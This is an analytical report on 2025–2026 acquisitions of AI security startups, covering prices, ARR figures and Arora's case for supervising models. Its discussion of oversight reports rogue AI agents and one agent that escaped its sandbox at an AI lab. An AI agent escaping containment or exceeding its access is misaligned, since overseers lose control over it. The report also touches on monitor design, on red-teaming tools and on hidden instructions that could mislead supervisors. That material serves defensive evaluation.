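Forrester says the vendors made these acquisitions to gain talent, get products sooner, and keep up with competitors. It says they needed "PhD-level experts" and signs that Fortune 500 companies were starting to buy. According to Forrester, the main motive was that no vendor wanted to be the only big one without "an AI security story".

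Palo Alto Networks could have afforded to build a model scanner and a red teaming tool itself. It spent $1.98 billion on research and development in the year it bought Protect AI, about three times the price of the startup. But hiring and developing specialists would have taken time, and Cisco already had a product on the market. On January 31, 2025, outside investors' shares in Palo Alto Networks were worth about $119.7 billion. If arriving late in AI security would have reduced that value by even 1%, or about $1.2 billion, Protect AI was cheap, however little it was selling.

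Nikesh Arora, the chair and chief executive, describes a similar bet more flatteringly in Palo Alto Networks' *2025 Annual Report & Proxy Statement* (2025), where he tells shareholders that the strategy is to develop products "before the demand fully materializes". This fits the company's accounts, which record no value for Protect AI's customers. An advertisement for Prisma AIRS comes before his letter, so the company evidently wanted investors to hear about its AI security business.

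John Donovan, Palo Alto Networks' lead independent director, lists earlier occasions when the company entered a market ahead of a shift, and praises its "foresight in developing a secure browser". The company had bought Talon, a maker of secure browsers, for $458.6 million in December 2023. It evidently uses "developing" to include buying a startup early and selling its product through a much larger sales force. Technology made up a larger share of the price for Talon than in any of the other deals, so the company has paid substantially for finished software when it thought the software was worth it.

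SentinelOne took a bigger risk for its size. CTech's *This is our AI advantage* reports that SentinelOne expected revenue of about $1.0 billion for the year, so Prompt Security cost it around 16% of a year's sales. Protect AI cost Palo Alto Networks about 7%. Barbara Larson, SentinelOne's chief financial officer, called the purchase a step towards building "the world's definitive AI security company". She was promoting the deal, and the phrase doesn't explain why SentinelOne couldn't have built the product itself. It does suggest that the company wanted AI security to define its business, and starting two years behind would have made that harder.

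SentinelOne also tied some of one executive's share awards to the annual recurring revenue (the yearly value of subscriptions in force) of Prompt Security and Observo AI. The payout can range from zero to twice its target. Tying the award to revenue suggests that SentinelOne was not buying the companies only for their engineers.

### Why the founders sold

The evidence on the sellers is much thinner. Forrester argues that protectionist policies hurt young security companies, which cannot build products and hire staff to satisfy every country's sovereignty rules. Heads of security also had little money to spend. Both pressures made "exiting early" and joining a large vendor for protection look sensible.

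This is an analyst's reading of the market, unsupported by quotes from founders. It is plausible for companies like Lakera, which has engineers in Zurich and San Francisco and customers who might ask where their prompts are processed. But tight budgets and national rules affect every kind of security startup, so they don't explain why so many AI security founders sold within a few months of each other.

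A simpler explanation, suggested by the prices, is that several large vendors wanted the same kind of product at the same time and were willing to pay $145 million or more for companies whose customers they valued at little or nothing. A founder who refused to sell would have had to win customers while competing against whichever rival the vendor bought instead. Forrester advises heads of security to ask their suppliers whether AI security will be bundled with existing products or charged separately. A startup selling only guardrails would find it very hard to beat a bundled competitor on price, and each acquisition made such a competitor more likely.

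## Sales and further purchases in 2026

Prisma AIRS, the platform that absorbed Protect AI, had just over 100 customers at the end of January 2026, more than three times as many as a quarter earlier, according to *Palo Alto Networks Inc (PANW) 2026 Q2 法說會逐字稿*, StatementDog's transcript of the company's February earnings call. Bookings (the value of new orders) only doubled over the same quarter, so the new customers probably placed small orders at first.

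Palo Alto Networks' *Q4 2026 Earnings Call* (2026) reported that the product had more than 800 customers and over $100 million of ARR by the end of July. Alspach's CRN article *5 Takeaways On Palo Alto Networks’ $4.5B Acquisition Deal, AI Growth* (2026) reports that on November 18 Nikesh Arora, the chief executive, raised those figures to more than 1,000 customers and nearly $170 million. The table compares these figures with the company's next-generation security ARR, which leaves out hardware and older subscriptions. The October total comes from *Palo Alto Networks Q1 FY27 revenue $3.44B (+39%), raises FY27 guide* (2026), secwatch.observer's summary of the company's regulatory filing.

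| Quarter ending | Prisma AIRS customers | Prisma AIRS ARR | ARR per customer | Next-generation security ARR | Prisma AIRS share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| January 2026 | Over 100 | – | – | $6.33 billion | – |
| July 2026 | Over 800 | Over $100 million | About $125,000 | $9.10 billion | 1.1% |
| October 2026 | Over 1,000 | Nearly $170 million | About $170,000 | $9.73 billion | 1.7% |

The averages and shares are rough because the company rounds its milestones, but they suggest that most of the recent growth came from customers spending more. Palo Alto Networks added about 700 customers in the six months to July but only about 200 in the next three, while ARR grew by more than half. The drop in new customers may be partly seasonal, because the company's sales are usually strongest at the end of its financial year in July.

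Arora calls Prisma AIRS the fastest-growing product in the company's history, and it accounted for up to a tenth of the growth in next-generation security ARR between July and October. It is still small compared with XSIAM, the company's system for collecting and searching security data, which had more than 1,000 customers and more than $700 million of ARR by the end of July. That ARR is about four times what Prisma AIRS earns from a similar number of customers.

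The $170 million also doesn't show the return on Protect AI, because Palo Alto Networks had its own guardrail before that purchase and has added other companies' technology since. Without a breakdown by module, outsiders can't tell how much of the money comes from the model scanning and red teaming that Protect AI brought.

### CrowdStrike and SentinelOne

CrowdStrike has a product of similar size. 24/7 Wall St. quoted its chief executive, George Kurtz, as saying in November that Falcon Guardian, which protects AI agents, had passed $100 million in ARR within its first year. Pangea's technology probably contributes to that revenue, but Kurtz gave no separate figure for it.

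中财网's *CRWD云安全ARR破10亿 AI升级驱动增长新周期* (2026), a Chinese market-news report, puts CrowdStrike's cloud security ARR at just over $1 billion, or about 16% of the company's total. That implies a total of roughly $6.3 billion. Falcon Guardian would be about 1.6% of that, almost the same share as Prisma AIRS has at Palo Alto Networks.

Tomer Weingarten, SentinelOne's chief executive, said the company's AI security ARR had tripled in the year to July 31, 2026, according to CTech's *SentinelOne’s $24.4 million restructuring charge hits profits as AI security ARR triples*. This figure is much harder to use because it includes Purple AI, an assistant that helps security staff investigate threats. Part of the increase therefore has nothing to do with protecting AI systems.

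The starting point is also a problem because SentinelOne did not yet own Prompt Security on July 31, 2025. It announced the purchase that August. If the earlier total leaves out Prompt Security's sales, the acquisition accounts for some of the tripling. The growth is more impressive if SentinelOne included those sales in the earlier total.

Weingarten said Prompt Security was the fastest-growing of the platform's offerings and named Bell Canada as a customer. He expected AI security to pass $100 million of ARR eventually, so it had not yet done so. SentinelOne's total ARR was $1.28 billion a quarter later, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *SentinelOne Q3 2027* (2026), so AI security was probably less than a tenth of the business, even including Purple AI.

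### How bundles blur the figures

Large customers often buy AI security as one item in a much bigger contract. In the quarter ending in July, a global payments company signed a $53 million deal with Palo Alto Networks, mainly for network security, and committed a high-seven-figure sum to Prisma AIRS. The vendor has to decide how much of such a contract's value to assign to each product. Palo Alto Networks (2026) defines next-generation security ARR as the annualized "allocated revenue" of its active contracts, and it presumably calculates its Prisma AIRS figure in a similar way.

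Suppose a bank wants software firewalls listed at $4 million a year and AI security listed at $1 million a year, and the vendor offers both for $4 million. Dividing the money in proportion to list prices gives AI security $800,000 of ARR, regardless of how much it contributed to the sale. Without AI security in the deal, the bank might still have paid $4 million for the firewalls, or it might have gone to a rival that offered both, costing the vendor the whole $4 million.

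Prepaid contracts also make it harder to judge demand for AI security. Under CrowdStrike's Falcon Flex, a customer commits to a total and then chooses which products to spend it on. Accounts that had adopted Flex supplied more than $1.35 billion of CrowdStrike's $4.92 billion of ARR in October 2025, and 24/7 Wall St.'s *CrowdStrike's Record Q3 Overshadowed by $43.9B Zscaler Deal* (2026) credits Flex with driving the record $419.2 million of ARR that the company added in the quarter to October 2026. A customer with money left in its commitment can try Falcon Guardian without a new budget. This helps adoption but makes the $100 million weaker evidence that companies would pay for AI security by itself. Credits that customers can spend on either Prisma AIRS or software firewalls create the same problem.

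Renewals would be the best evidence that customers find these products useful. For example, a bank might renew a separately priced guardrail after dealing with its false alarms for a year. Few customers have had to make that choice because the products are so new.

### Portkey, Koi and the traffic of AI agents

Palo Alto Networks kept buying companies while Prisma AIRS grew. On May 29, 2026, it completed its purchase of Portkey, which makes an AI gateway (Palo Alto Networks, 2026). An AI gateway is software that routes all requests from a company's applications to the models they use through one place.

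A bank might have a customer chatbot, a tool that summarises complaints and an agent that checks invoices, each built by a different team on a different model. Without a gateway, each team manages its own passwords, spending and filters. If the bank uses a gateway, the invoice agent sends its request there, and the gateway can check the agent's identity and permissions, run a guardrail over the text and pick a suitable model. When the reply comes back, the gateway can check that too, record the exchange and count the tokens. If the agent gets stuck in a loop and makes thousands of calls to the model, the gateway can cut it off to limit the bill.

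Cost control gives developers a reason to use a gateway even if they have no interest in security. This may be a gateway's main commercial advantage over a plain guardrail, which developers tend to see as slowing down their applications. Palo Alto Networks made Portkey the core gateway for Prisma AIRS and planned to connect it to two other acquisitions, CyberArk (now called Idira, which controls what people and agents are allowed to do) and Chronosphere (which monitors running software).

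The gateway can inspect only the traffic that developers send through it. If a programmer installs an agent on a laptop and connects it directly to a model, the gateway has no record of it. Koi, another startup that Palo Alto Networks bought in 2026, covers some of this gap. It looks for AI software on the device itself, including browser extensions, plug-ins and MCP servers, which are small programs that give an agent access to tools and data. Palo Alto Networks had been using Koi's product since the summer of 2025, before it bought the company. By the end of July the combined endpoint product had more than 100 customers.

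### Applied Compute

On November 18, Palo Alto Networks (2026) announced a much larger and more unusual purchase, agreeing to pay $4.5 billion in shares for Applied Compute, which helps companies train and run open-weight models. The developer of an open-weight model publishes the numbers that make it up, so anyone can download the model, run it on their own computers and change it. Applied Compute specialises in post-training, the further training that adapts a general model to a particular job. A bank could use post-training to adapt a downloaded model to its own products and procedures without sending its records to another company's model.

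The deal needs antitrust clearance, and the companies expect to close it between February and April 2027. At the agreed price of $337.16 a share, the sellers would receive about 13.3 million shares, or 1.6% of Palo Alto Networks. Applied Compute reached $100 million of annualized revenue within 18 months of its founding, so the price is 45 times that revenue. Palo Alto Networks expects Applied Compute to contribute more than $1 billion of ARR by the financial year ending in July 2029. The price will look reasonable if it does, but revenue would have to grow about tenfold in under three years.

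Applied Compute was not an AI security startup in the way that Protect AI was. Arora said training and securing companies' AI could become bigger than everything Palo Alto Networks does today. He wanted to earn money from the use of models as well as from protecting them.

### Arora's case for a supervising model

Arora argues that the rogue agents companies disclosed during 2026 showed that nobody can list in advance everything an agent might do. A security product therefore has to judge whether an action fits the application's purpose instead of relying on a list of forbidden actions, and an outsider lacks the knowledge to do that. He told analysts that he could not make sense of another company's software because he had no part in training it: "I don't know how it's supposed to behave". His solution is for the team that trains the application's model to train a second model at the same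 time to supervise the first. By his reasoning, Palo Alto Networks had to enter the training business to build good supervision.

The first half of this is a good argument against relying on guardrails alone. An agent waiving a $40 fee could be routine at one bank and a serious breach at another, and a general-purpose filter can't distinguish the two from the text of the request. Liu's test of downloadable detectors found mistakes of this kind. A supervisor trained on thousands of the bank's own fee decisions should do better.

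The inference from "knows how the application should behave" to "trained the application" is much weaker. The bank can give any vendor its written rules on fees, records of past decisions and a list of the agent's permissions, and the vendor can build a supervisor from those without taking part in the model's training. The trainer has extra knowledge, such as which examples the model learned from and where it performed badly. But training doesn't always produce the behaviour the trainers intended, which is part of the reason for having a supervisor.

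Training the two models together may even make the supervisor worse. If the bank's past decisions contain a mistake, such as years of refunds that broke its own rules, both models could learn to treat the mistake as normal. The supervisor also has to read some of the text the agent reads, so a hidden instruction in a document could mislead both. A supervisor built by a separate team on a different model would be less likely to make the same mistakes as the agent. Companies use outside auditors for much the same reason, even though the staff who prepared the accounts know them better.

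Arora's explanation of the rogue agents had also shifted. On the September earnings call he described an agent that escaped its sandbox (a sealed-off test environment) at an AI lab "because its access had never been properly restricted". He called this an identity problem and recommended Idira, the product that came from his $25 billion purchase of CyberArk. In November he presented rogue agents as a reason to train supervising models, which his next purchase would let him sell. Both explanations can be partly right, since a company can restrict an agent's access and also monitor how it uses the access it has. But if tighter permissions would have stopped the September agent, that example is poor evidence that companies need a supervising model. Permissions are also cheaper, and they limit an agent regardless of what it has read.

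Arora's argument also poses a problem for Prisma AIRS, which protects applications that Palo Alto Networks did not train and has more than 1,000 paying customers. If the argument holds without exception, those customers have bought a product that cannot work reliably. He presumably means that supervision would be better if his company did the training, which is a more modest and believable claim. The rising sales don't settle the question, because they measure what companies are willing to buy, and many bought before they could know how well the product worked.

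A fair test would be relatively simple to run. It would compare two supervisors for the same agent, one trained alongside the agent and one built by an outside team given only the written rules and past records. Both would face the same mix of ordinary tasks and attacks, and the test would measure how many attacks each catches and how much legitimate work each interrupts. Arora offered no such comparison. Without one, the $4.5 billion purchase looks mostly like a bet on the market for custom models, with better supervision as a plausible additional benefit.

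### CrowdStrike's three purchases

CrowdStrike announced three purchases in the same month. On November 3 it disclosed plans to buy Fiddler AI and Dreadnode for a reported $495 million, about four-fifths of it for Fiddler (Deutscher, 2026, *CrowdStrike to acquire cybersecurity startups Fiddler AI, Dreadnode for reported $495M*). The combined price is nearly twice what CrowdStrike reportedly paid for Pangea a year earlier.

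Fiddler lets developers test an agent before launch, trying different models and settings to find the combination with the least risk. If the agent still misbehaves, they can go through its reasoning and find the step that went wrong. This addresses a common complaint that guardrails can block a bad reply but give developers little help in preventing the next one. Fiddler also sells its own guardrail, a set of models called Centor that it says adds less than 80 milliseconds to each request. CrowdStrike already had Pangea for that job and had advertised a quicker response for it, so Fiddler's diagnostic tools seem the more likely reason for the purchase.

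Dreadnode fills a clearer gap, because Pangea had mainly sold guardrails and AI usage monitoring. Dreadnode attacks agents with more than 100 techniques, checks the MCP servers they use and ranks the weaknesses it finds by severity. CrowdStrike plans to feed these findings into Falcon Guardian to recommend fixes.

Falcon Guardian also gained an "AI Kill Switch" that month. An administrator can use it to shut down an agent, cut off its network access and stop it from starting again. The switch is manual, so an agent can do a lot of damage in the minutes before an analyst reads an alert.

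The third deal is much larger. On November 23, CrowdStrike agreed to buy Zscaler, which inspects companies' internet traffic in its own cloud, for about $43.9 billion in shares. Zscaler's shareholders would receive 1.135 CrowdStrike shares for each of theirs. The deal needs regulatory approval and is expected to close between August 2027 and January 2028 (Kerravala, 2026, *CrowdStrike's Zscaler deal is a $44B vote for platformization*).

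AI security is a small part of what CrowdStrike would get, but the deal would put Pangea under the same owner as SPLX, the red-teaming startup that Zscaler bought in November 2025. CrowdStrike would then have two red-teaming products, SPLX's and Dreadnode's, and would probably merge them or drop one. It is unlikely to do either before August 2027, but SPLX customers would be wise to ask about it when they renew.

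The merger makes more technical sense for securing AI agents than for securing most other software. An agent runs on a laptop or server and reaches models, tools and data over the network. CrowdStrike's sensor can record what the agent does on the device, and Zscaler's service can inspect where its traffic goes. Kerravala argues that a vendor with only one of these sees half of what the agent does. The two companies were already partners, with more than 2,000 shared customers and 16 links between their products. He sees the merger as evidence that partnership was not enough.

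The merger may have a more ordinary purpose, which is to sell more to existing customers. About 8,000 Zscaler customers don't yet buy from CrowdStrike, and the merged company could offer them everything on a single Flex contract. That would be a good reason to merge even if the existing links worked perfectly. Kerravala's own standard for a real platform is one set of data and one set of rules, so that a detection on a laptop automatically changes what the network allows. CrowdStrike cannot start combining the products until the deal closes, so customers are unlikely to have such a platform before 2028.

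### OpenAI and Promptfoo

The buyers also included a developer of AI models, OpenAI, which purchased Promptfoo. Promptfoo makes open-source software for red teaming AI applications. It also makes ModelAudit, one of the model scanners the eBay researchers tested.

If red-teaming uncovers a weakness in one of OpenAI's models, OpenAI can retrain the model, whereas a security vendor like CrowdStrike can only put a filter in front of it. Arora didn't mention OpenAI, but by his reasoning it should also be better placed than any security company to supervise applications built on its models, because it trained them.

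The purchase gives OpenAI a conflict of interest when customers use Promptfoo to choose between models. A bank comparing OpenAI's model with Anthropic's would now be using a test that OpenAI owns. Even without rigging the results, OpenAI could favor its own models by writing more tests for weaknesses it has already fixed, or by supporting its new models sooner than its rivals'. Because the code is open, the bank can at least read the tests and add its own.

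### Neutral tools with new owners

The number of independent AI security startups fell again in 2026. Portkey, Koi, Promptfoo, Fiddler and Dreadnode were all independent at the start of the year. Companies that chose one of them to avoid depending on a large vendor are now customers of a large vendor or soon will be.

The buyers also took over the startups' free tools. Palo Alto Networks, for example, became responsible for ModelScan and an open prompt-injection detector when it bought Protect AI. An open-source licence lets customers keep the code they have and lets anyone copy and develop it, but it doesn't oblige the new owner to keep improving it. Updates matter more for security tools than for most software, because an outdated scanner will miss new file formats and new ways of hiding code while still labelling files as safe. Outside volunteers can fix the code, but they don't have the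 owner's staff or private collection of attacks. The owner also has a commercial reason to put its best detection into the paid product.

Lee Klarich, Palo Alto Networks' product and technology chief, argues that customers benefit from these purchases because his company integrates the products for them. This helps a bank with a small security team. A large vendor is also less likely than a startup to run out of money and leave its customers without support.

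Palo Alto Networks' purchase of Portkey makes it harder for customers to switch to other vendors. A bank that runs Portkey's gateway might want to use it with Check Point's guardrail. Before the purchase, Portkey had every reason to make that work well, but Palo Alto Networks has less reason to because it sells a competing guardrail. It could keep the connection but test it less often, or give its own guardrail new features first. The bank would notice only gradually, and by then its applications, logs and rules would all depend on the gateway. The bank can best protect itself before signing, when it can still ask for a separate price for each product, the right to export its logs and rules, and a commitment to support other vendors' guardrails for the length of the contract.
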